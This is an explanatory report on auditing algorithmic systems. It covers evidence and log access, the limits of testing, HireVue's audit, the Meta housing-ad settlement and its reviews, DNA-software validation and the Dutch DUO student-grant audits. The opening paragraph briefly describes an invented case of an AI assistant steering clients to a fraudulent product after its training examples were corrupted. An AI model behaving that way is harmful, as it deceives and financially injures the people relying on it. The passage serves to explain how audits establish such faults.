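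Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The provider can inspect the model and, with high confidence, traces the behavior to corrupted training examples. The firm has logs and documents but not the model, so it can rule out some explanations but reaches only medium confidence. The regulator has a few transcripts and learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not whether the model or its inputs caused the behavior.

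The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* puts the minimum retention period for the logs at six months. Many disputes take longer. The Kenwood students sued nearly 13 months after the police stopped them, so under a six-month rule the logs could have been deleted by then unless someone had ordered them preserved. Documentation is also often incomplete. According to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers often treat it as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

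Missing records can even help a company. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by supplying little evidence. Presuming non-compliance instead gives the company a reason to keep records and hand them over. This would be harsh on an organisation that lost its logs innocently, but a regulator could apply the presumption only where the law required the organisation to keep the missing records.

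### Why tests miss rare faults

When records are missing, an auditor may have to rely on new tests, which are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure. If the system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

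*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

That bound may sound reassuring, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would probably escape the same audit:

(1 − 1/10,000)^3000 = 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests has about a 74% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A system used a million times a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

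The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each result is independent of the others. If a fault appears only with a kind of request the auditor never tries, no number of tests will find it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behavior that does not appear in controlled tests.

Logs of real use contain conditions that the auditor failed to imagine, and the auditor can search the whole record for them. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a log of a million uses should contain about 100 examples, and complaints, accident times or staff overrides can lead the auditor to them. An auditor who only read 3,000 entries at random would miss the fault as often as one who ran 3,000 new tests.

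Logs also have gaps. A gun detector that misses a pistol records no alert, so the auditor must learn of the pistol from another source. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, also told Krywko that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. White-box methods can help with that because auditors can use them to search for inputs that cause failures.

### HireVue's audit by ORCAA

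The audit HireVue commissioned shows that an auditor may examine very little even when the client claims to have offered full access. Companies such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs have used HireVue's software to assess job candidates. After critics said that its assessments of video interviews were biased, HireVue hired ORCAA. In a January 2021 press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

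ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, a hiring test for early-career candidates. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, its auditors interviewed HireVue employees, customers, job candidates and experts on fairness, and identified concerns for the company to address. They did not examine the algorithm's code or training data.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited the auditors' access in any way. She said ORCAA had asked to focus on one use so that the discussions would be concrete, and that the two companies chose one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment, so only the client's version is public.

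Interviews can uncover problems that a statistical test would miss, such as candidates not understanding how the software judges them, but they cannot measure whether the software rejects one group more often than another. Yet the sentence in the press release reads as a judgment of HireVue's predictions in general. HireVue replied that the release had specified the narrow scope and that it had made the report publicly available, but readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which made the claim hard to check or discuss.

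The study may have been useful to HireVue, but the publicity came close to audit-washing. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, praised ORCAA's analysis as thoughtful but accused HireVue of undermining the field by using the analysis as marketing. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. HireVue's case suggests that auditors should also list what they examined, because they may not use the access they are offered.

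### Companies' objections and the arrangements offered in reply

Companies usually resist access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and all three concerns have some substance. A company's training methods may be its most valuable secret. Logs can contain users' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after an organisation had disguised or aggregated the data. Anyone who steals a model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards. Even black-box access carries some risk, because outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities.

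But companies already trust their employees with these secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since rival developers regularly try to recruit them. Companies also have a reason to refuse that better confidentiality would not remove. O'Neil told The Markup that potential clients' lawyers worry about finding a problem the company can't fix, because it could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about it.

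Several arrangements can protect secrets while giving auditors more than black-box access:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface for running white-box tests | The auditor never holds a copy of the model | Some results could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters |
| Secure room at the company | Models and files stay on site | The company may control the time, questions and materials |
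| Confidential report to a regulator | Secrets stay out of the public version | Outsiders cannot check the findings |
| Intermediary that receives selected data | Users' individual records can stay private | Summary figures cannot explain one person's case |

With a remote interface, auditors could develop tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues consider designing such interfaces an unsolved problem, because more flexible access also makes the model easier to reconstruct.

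Secure rooms are better established. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the company had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. That addresses the concern about redactions, but the questions were still limited and the researchers still couldn't test the main model.

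Confidential reporting gives a regulator the full findings, as with Facebook's privacy assessments. It works only if the regulator has the staff and the will to act, and people harmed by a system may need separate rights to see the evidence. An intermediary can limit what outsiders receive, as when the consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's housing advertisements using aggregate data. Such data may be enough to verify whether a target for whole groups was met.

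Non-disclosure agreements are common in financial auditing, but they become a problem when they cover the audit's findings as well as the company's secrets. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

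Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a developer could object to an auditor's specific request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that won't open its model could bargain by offering more queries and computing power instead. Their results indicate that this bargain could be fair in a test for unequal treatment, but that an auditor who suspects the company of substituting better answers would gain almost nothing from it.

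## The standard applied: the audits of Meta's housing advertisements

An auditor given everything they ask for can still miss a harm that the standard doesn't cover. In at least four reports published in 2023 and 2024, the consultancy Guidehouse verified that Meta had met agreed targets for showing housing advertisements more evenly to men and women and to different racial groups. In 2025, university researchers bought their own advertisements and found that the system Meta built to meet those targets also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached for the same money. The targets don't cover how many people see an advertisement, so both findings can be true.

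### Skewed delivery and the 2019 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, such as adults living near a certain city. Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see the advertisement, partly by predicting who is likely to respond. Bias can enter at either step, and people rarely know when it has kept them from seeing a housing advertisement.

Journalists first examined targeting, and ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook, as Meta was then called, let advertisers exclude users by race. Academics later examined delivery. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to use paired advertisements to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. If the advertiser makes the same neutral choices for both advertisements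 in a pair, those choices cannot explain a difference in who sees them. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender and race even with neutral choices by the advertiser.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019. The following day, Facebook settled a separate lawsuit brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) summarises the settlement's main terms. Facebook had to remove options that let housing advertisers target people by race, sex or another characteristic protected under the Fair Housing Act, or by anything closely associated with one. It had to publish housing advertisements in a searchable library and modify Lookalike Audiences, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The modified version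 was called Special Ad Audiences.

Sapiezynski and colleagues then audited both versions of the tool and, according to Imana and colleagues, found that demographic bias persisted despite the changes. Facebook had modified the tool as promised. But the terms, as summarised in the 2022 agreement, set no figure for how balanced the resulting audiences had to be, so an auditor checking compliance could have confirmed the modification without discovering the remaining bias.

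### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, after more than three years of negotiation, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), which Meta co-signed, sets out three allegations:

- Until at least 2019, Meta let advertisers include or exclude people using categories based on protected characteristics.
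- Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences built housing audiences partly from those characteristics.
- Meta's delivery algorithms also relied on them to predict who would respond to an advertisement.

Meta denied all three allegations and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct. It agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act, and to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to reduce differences between the audience eligible to see a housing advertisement and the audience that saw it.

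The settlement the judge approved on 27 June did not specify how far the gap had to narrow. Meta and the department had until 16 December to agree on targets, and without an agreement the settlement would lapse at the end of the year. They needed a short extension, and on 9 January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the judge a letter with the agreed targets and confirmed that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. Meta therefore helped write the standard for its own audit, which is normal in a settlement but gave the company a reason to prefer targets it knew it could reach.

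### How the standard measures one advertisement

The measurement starts with the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and who received at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. An impression is one display of an advertisement. For each demographic group, Meta calculates two shares:

- **The eligible ratio** is the group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
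- **The delivery ratio** is the group's share of the impressions of the housing advertisement itself.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For sex, the sum covers men and women. For race, it covers African American, Hispanic, white and all other users. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the advertisement's impressions and women 0.6:

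½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

The variance in the example is 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two ratios match: 10 of every 100, from women to men. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. This measure differs from the variance used in ordinary statistics, which averages squared differences.

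A fixed threshold of 10% allows large relative shortfalls for small groups. In a hypothetical eligible audience, African American users make up 15%, Hispanic users 20%, white users 55% and others 10%. An advertisement delivered to these groups in shares of 5%, 20%, 65% and 10% has a variance of 10%, although African American users received only a third of their eligible share. The four-fifths rule from employment practice compares rates instead of subtracting shares, and this advertisement would fall far short of it.

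The eligible ratio also depends on how many advertisements people already see. If 100 eligible men each saw 30 advertisements in the past month and 100 eligible women each saw 10, men received 3,000 of the 4,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 0.75. A housing advertisement shown to men three times as often as to women would then have a variance of zero. A practical reason for this baseline is that people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any advertisement. But *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the nonprofit Upturn, recommends goals that do not depend on past delivery, which may itself have been skewed.

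### How Meta's system changes delivery

Meta holds an automatic auction each time it has space to show someone an advertisement. Each competing advertisement receives a total value, and the highest wins:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click or take some other action the advertiser wants. Meta usually sets the bids too, because most advertisers just give it a budget to spend.

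The Variance Reduction System adds a multiplier to the bid. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares the delivery ratios with the eligible ratios. If women have received too few impressions, for example, it can raise the bid for people it predicts will bring the ratios closer together, or lower it for others. It repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't hold data on their race. It estimates race from surname and postal area, using public census figures and a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It adds random noise to the totals to stop anyone working out an individual's race from them. The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of each user's data and the latest measurement of variance. It does not receive any individual's race or sex.

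### The targets and the results

The targets apply to coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold. Meta must meet eight targets, one for each combination of threshold (10% or 5%), characteristic (sex or race) and impression count (at least 300 or more than 1,000). The targets rose in three stages during 2023.

Guidehouse's findings for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were as follows:

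| Share of advertisements with | Target, April 2023 | Result, to April 2023 | Target since December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
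| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The first results come from Guidehouse's 2023 report, and the next and last come from its two 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* and dated 1 March and 30 October. The October report also covers advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Of these, 93.7% had a variance of 10% or less by sex, against a required 90.2%, and 83.8% did by race, against a required 80.1%. Meta met all eight targets.

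Coverage improved on every row of the table, most of all for race at the stricter threshold. The targets still permit considerable uneven delivery, since they allow 19% of Meta's larger housing advertisements to exceed a 10% variance by race and 39% to exceed 5%. In the summer of 2024, about one in seven exceeded the 10% threshold.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. If the department had refused, it could have proposed its own candidate, and the judge would have settled any remaining disagreement. The reviewer had to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and could not be anyone who had worked for either side on the case. Guidehouse therefore had more protection from its client than an ordinary commissioned auditor has.

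Guidehouse built an artificial dataset of users and housing advertisements, covering ten days, to examine how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race, adds noise and calculates variance. It then recalculated variance and coverage from Meta's actual figures for each advertisement. In both 2024 reports, its results differed from Meta's by 0.0 percentage points on every target. This rules out errors in the final arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the underlying figures were right, because Meta supplied them.

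The artificial data revealed more. Meta measures an eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. While looking into Guidehouse's analysis for late 2023, Meta found that a fault had made many of its real samples too small. Between 24 November and 31 December, only 73.2% of samples contained all the users requested, and about one in ten contained less than three-quarters of them.

Guidehouse calculated how much the smallest samples could have inflated Meta's coverage and concluded that Meta would have passed regardless. The margin was thin. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the race result at the 10% threshold was 81.3% against a required 80.1%. Guidehouse also had only five weeks of sampling data, so it had to extrapolate to the other three months. By the summer of 2024, at least 99.9% of samples contained three-quarters or more of the users requested, which met the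 expected standard. An outsider buying test advertisements could hardly have found this fault, and the repeated reviews showed that it had been fixed.

Guidehouse stated that it had no individual-level data from the period under review. Imana and colleagues add that it ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs, so it could do little to confirm that Meta had counted impressions correctly or assigned them to the right groups.

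The settlement allowed Guidehouse, the reviewer, to request any information it believed necessary to verify whether Meta had met the targets, and the judge could rule on a refusal. But Guidehouse could verify every target without knowing what an advertisement cost or how many different people saw it, so Meta would have had a good argument for refusing to supply either figure.

The consequences of failure also depended on the targets. If Meta missed them in one four-month period, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond. The parties could begin the formal dispute procedure on that ground only after two consecutive misses, and at least 60 days of talks had to follow before the department could take an alleged violation to the judge. Meta faced no consequence under this procedure for a harm that the targets did not measure.

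### How an advertisement can comply without helping anyone

Suppose men and women have equal eligible ratios, and a housing advertisement receives 600 impressions from men and 400 from women. Its variance is 10%, so it already passes the looser threshold. To reach zero, Meta could move 100 impressions from men to women, giving 500 each. It could also stop showing the advertisement to some of the men:

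| | Men | Women | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After moving impressions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| After cutting impressions | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |

In the last row, men have lost 200 impressions and women have gained none. Economists and computer scientists call this leveling down. The formula gives the same result here as for the real improvement in the row above, because it uses shares, not totals. Imana and colleagues point out that no term of the settlement prevents total impressions from falling.

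The formula also counts displays instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible ratios are equal, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have learned about the home. Advertisers already distinguish impressions from reach, which is the number of different accounts that see an advertisement. Imana and colleagues recommend basing the standard on reach.

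Coverage has a different weakness, which is that every advertisement above the minimum counts the same. Imagine ten housing advertisements. Nine have 2,000 impressions each and comply, and one has a million and does not. Coverage is 9 out of 10, or 90%, comfortably above the 81% target for race. But the compliant advertisements account for only 18,000 of 1,018,000 impressions:

18,000 ÷ 1,018,000 ≈ 1.8%

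Imana and colleagues tested how much this could matter, using a sample of almost 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024 that had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 19% of advertisements with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of that total, so a platform that exempted them could meet an 81% target while leaving almost four-fifths of its impressions uncorrected. Exempting 19% at random would leave only about 19% of impressions uncorrected. The calculation assumes that impressions are distributed among housing advertisements as they are among political ones, which the researchers consider consistent with Meta's published data.

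The standard would allow Meta to exempt its largest customers, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Guidehouse could probably check, because Meta gives it the number of impressions for each advertisement. It could add up the impressions of the compliant advertisements and report their share of the total. The targets do not require this calculation, but Imana and colleagues recommend it.

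Meta's targets cover only sex and estimated race, but the Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and having children in the household. Ebadolahi notes that the targets also overlook discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. For example, an eligible audience might be divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If half of an advertisement's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen the advertisement.

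### Tests with and without the system

Imana and colleagues then measured how the system affects real advertisements. They had only an ordinary advertiser's access, so they needed a way to switch the system on and off. Meta applies it to advertisements that the advertiser labels as housing, employment or credit. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would break Meta's rules, so the researchers ran advertisements for other things twice each, once with a housing label and once without.

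The researchers ran six advertisements, one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product, and two for universities. They expected the hair product to go mostly to Black women and golf mostly to white men if the system was off. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, each with 7,500 Black men and the same number of Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so they arranged the lists to make location reveal it. Every advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Testing the six advertisements for both sex and race, with three repetitions, gave 36 pairs.

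The system reduced variance. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of all their advertisements with the system on. This weakens the figures, because it guarantees that the advertisements will look fairly close to the target overall. It doesn't guarantee that each one will be close, however, and advertisements for products as different as golf and hair care ended up with nearly the same racial mix. This is good evidence that the system was moving their audiences toward a common mix.

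The drawback was that turning the system on reduced the average number of people who saw each advertisement by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These figures largely measure the same effect, since each advertisement had the same $20 budget.

The researchers looked at the hair product in more detail to see who lost out. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw the advertisement less when the system was on, which is leveling down. In a fifth, one group saw it substantially less, without a matching gain for the other. They later corrected a mistake in their published figures for men and say the correction did not change their conclusions.

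None of the 36 pairs used a real housing advertisement, and the exact percentages may not apply to larger budgets or other states. The two versions in each pair went to different lists of voters so that they would not compete with each other, but they may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers. The researchers inferred from public statements that a housing label switches the system on, and anything else the label changes would look like an effect of the system. Even so, most pairs showed lower reach, which a fixed budget combined with adjusted bids could plausibly explain.

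A loss of reach might be worth accepting if fairer delivery required it, so the researchers tested whether it did. They divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate $5 campaign for each. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same money. This suggests that the loss of reach came from the way Meta chose to meet the targets. Advertisers often lack the information to split their budgets like this, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. The researchers do not present the method as a finished solution, and an equal budget does not guarantee equal impressions.

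### The case for the settlement

The Justice Department presented the agreement as the first to place Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department concluded that the system would "substantially reduce the variances" by sex and estimated race. It also expected federal monitoring to send a message to other technology companies. In a joint memorandum, the department and Meta argued that the terms were fair, clear and well matched to the complaint. Without a settlement, the government would have had to litigate against a company that denied housing law covered its conduct, and the government might have lost.

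Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an advertisement even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or postal code. Correcting this requires some knowledge of race, and Meta addressed privacy concerns by saying its method could supply that knowledge without identifying individuals. Austin (2023), writing as Meta's head of civil rights, added in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the industry had not agreed on how to make advertising fair but that Meta could not wait for a consensus.

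The settlement's greatest strength is its numerical standard. SafeRent's validator must find a tenant score "valid", but the term is not defined, and Earnest decides for itself how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Guidehouse could check Meta's compliance by comparing two figures, 93.7% and 90.2%, which left neither company room to argue about the result. Variance also fell in the researchers' own tests, so the improvement was not limited to Meta's reported figures.

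The tests also show what happened where the standard did not apply. In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in the United States. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement under each label:

| Label on the advertisement | Share of viewers who were Black |
|---|---|
| None, so the system was off | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
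| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at about 42%. The system brought the housing version of the advertisement almost to that level and barely changed the others. Meta had announced the same system for all three categories, but a reviewer was checking the numbers only for housing. Although the test used only one advertisement, the result supports the department's view that binding targets were needed.

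A revised settlement could meet most of the researchers' objections while keeping the same approach. It could count people instead of impressions, set separate coverage targets for small and large advertisements, and forbid a fall in total impressions. The 2022 agreement allowed Meta and the department to jointly ask the judge for changes, but the auditor was hired to verify whether Meta met the existing targets and had no duty to propose better ones.

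### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with Meta's obligation under the settlement to run the system and submit to reviews. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system for housing advertisements since then, or whether anyone still reviews it. Shortly before that date, Meta's developer documentation still listed housing as a special category with audience restrictions. But those restrictions concern targeting, so they could remain even if Meta stopped correcting delivery.

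The record of the final 18 months is also thin. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The latest covers the summer of 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December. Under the settlement's four-month schedule, five more reporting periods would have ended before oversight did. In December 2023, Meta promised to post reports on its website "on an ongoing basis", but by July 2026 it had not updated that page again.

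The government could still act if biased delivery returned. It had promised not to sue Meta over these allegations while the settlement lasted, but it permanently gave up only the claims it had when the settlement began. A case over later conduct would need evidence, and Guidehouse's regular figures had been the easiest source. Outside researchers can still run paired advertisements, but they cannot see Meta's eligible ratios or the full set of housing advertisements.

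### DNA-matching software and a standard that is too vague

Meta's targets were precise but narrow. Vague standards cause different problems, as American crime laboratories have found with software that analyses mixed DNA. Courts increasingly rely on these programs, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of them. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

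A laboratory analyst gives the software a DNA sample from a crime scene and one from a suspect. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. The ratio depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, as well as on the total amount of DNA and how much came from each person. A laboratory must therefore test which kinds of sample the software handles acceptably before using it in criminal cases.

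Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. The laboratories conduct them internally, before any known failure, but follow a published standard, ASB 018, which a forensic standards body issued in 2020. The researchers compared five audit reports from laboratories of different sizes with the standard's formal requirements and its stated aims. All five could be interpreted as compliant with the requirements but fell short of the aims.

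The five laboratories mostly measured the software alone, although the standard's developers wanted them to test the whole process, including the people who use the software. The developers also wanted reports detailed enough for outsiders to evaluate, but the reports omitted information that a reader would need to verify their claims. Most seriously, the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no limits on the software's use, although the audits were supposed to set limits wherever it had failed in testing.

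Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the requirements. ASB 018 leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" some matters, which they can do with little or no testing. The researchers recommend that standards specify the minimum work and who must do it, and that people from outside the laboratories help write them. Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and "could be interpreted as compliant" is the researchers' judgment, which a stricter reader might dispute. But when a standard allows such different readings, laboratories have little reason to choose the stricter one.

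Judges rely on these audits when they decide whether a jury may hear the evidence. In one federal case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. In two others, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A defendant cannot argue that a sample fell outside the validated range if the laboratory's audit never set a limit.

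## What the findings give affected people and regulators

In the American DNA cases, a laboratory's own audit could help a judge decide whether to admit the software's results. In the Netherlands, outside audits of a fraud check led the government to discard the check's evidence in about 10,000 cases at once. The government began repaying students in September 2025, and in April 2026 it accepted liability for the harm caused by decisions that resulted from the check.

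### How DUO chose students to check

The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO) is the Dutch student-finance agency. It pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and the difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO looked for them in four steps. The education ministry, the Ministerie van OCW, described these steps to parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) of 1 March and Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) of 11 November:

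1. A program gave each student risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents scored higher.
2. DUO staff worked down the list from the highest scores and chose whom to visit. They passed over student houses and care institutions, and looked for signs such as registration at a relative's address.
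3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned neighbours, then wrote a report.
4. DUO read the report and decided whether the student had been entitled to the larger grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

DUO's program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It never received a student's nationality or origin. Maryland's inspector general relied on a similar fact when he cleared the Kenwood gun detector of bias, but DUO's case shows that this is weak evidence. The adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents, on average, than other people do, so a rule based on that distance selects them more often even though it doesn't use origin.

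In June 2023 several Dutch news organisations reported that DUO mostly accused students with a migration background. Of the students who had gone to court, 97% had a migration background. The minister stopped the selection process immediately, and DUO switched to checking a random sample.

### What the auditors measured

The ministry hired the consultancy PwC to examine the whole process, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Both were commissioned audits, but their findings were so damaging to the clients that it is hard to suspect the auditors of leniency.

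PwC held 52 interviews and studied about 3,500 documents for *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). It had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared students from neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background to students from neighbourhoods with few. It reversed the usual four-fifths rule because selection for a check is a disadvantage, dividing the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and treating a result below 80% as disproportionate. For example, if 5% of the majority and 10% of the minority are selected, the result is 50%.

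The manual selection failed this test, while the automated scoring failed it only in some years. PwC found that 69% of the students selected for further investigation had not misused the grant. That proportion stayed fairly constant for over a decade, but DUO did not change its method in response. Officials noted in February 2010 that the selection mostly picked vocational students with names that didn't sound Dutch, but they neither changed the criteria nor told parliament.

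Better data made the result worse for DUO. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group totals on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these to compare students of non-European migrant background with students of Dutch origin. The figures for 2014 were as follows:

| What happened | How often, compared with students of Dutch origin |
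|---|---|
| The program rated the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff picked the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| The student received a visit that revealed no misuse | 3.0 times |

Manual selection added to the bias even among students whom the program had placed in the same risk category. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that instructions such as skipping student houses may have contributed. The minister sent the results to parliament on 22 May and wrote in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) that the distortion appeared even stronger than PwC's work had suggested. PwC's neighbourhood-based method probably understated the difference, because a neighbourhood is only a rough guide to a person's origin.

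The audits also tested whether the criteria predicted misuse. Random samples of students whom DUO had visited in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict it well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. This mattered legally because European law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, and DUO could hardly make that case for criteria that did not help it find misuse.

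Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, later asked whether an auditor could have found the bias without data on origin. Their software repeatedly split the 2014 students to isolate those whom the program most often rated high risk, which produced three groups. In the group flagged most often, 50% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the group flagged least often, the figures were 3% and 10%.

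Auditors can use the method to decide where to look when privacy law prevents them from getting data on ethnicity. In this case, though, the program's rules already showed which students it flagged most. The auditors learned how many of those students had a migrant background only from the national statistics. The researchers acknowledge that their software cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

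### From apology to payment

The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024 but offered no money at that point. Gülsüm Çekiç, a lawyer for several students, objected in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* that "for now they have only said sorry". In November 2024 the education minister, Eppo Bruins, decided to reverse every fine and every reclaimed grant from the risk-based checks. In April 2026 a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, added compensation for harm, which she described in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

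| | Repayment, decided in 2024 | Compensation, announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | About 10,000 students whom DUO penalised | The same students, and about 12,000 who had a visit but no penalty |
| What they receive | The fine, the reclaimed grant and any grant they missed as a result | €2,000 plus interest if penalised, €500 if only visited |
| Budget for students | About €47 million | About €40 million |
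| Budget for running costs | €14 million | About €40 million |
| Expected completion | 2028 | 2030 |

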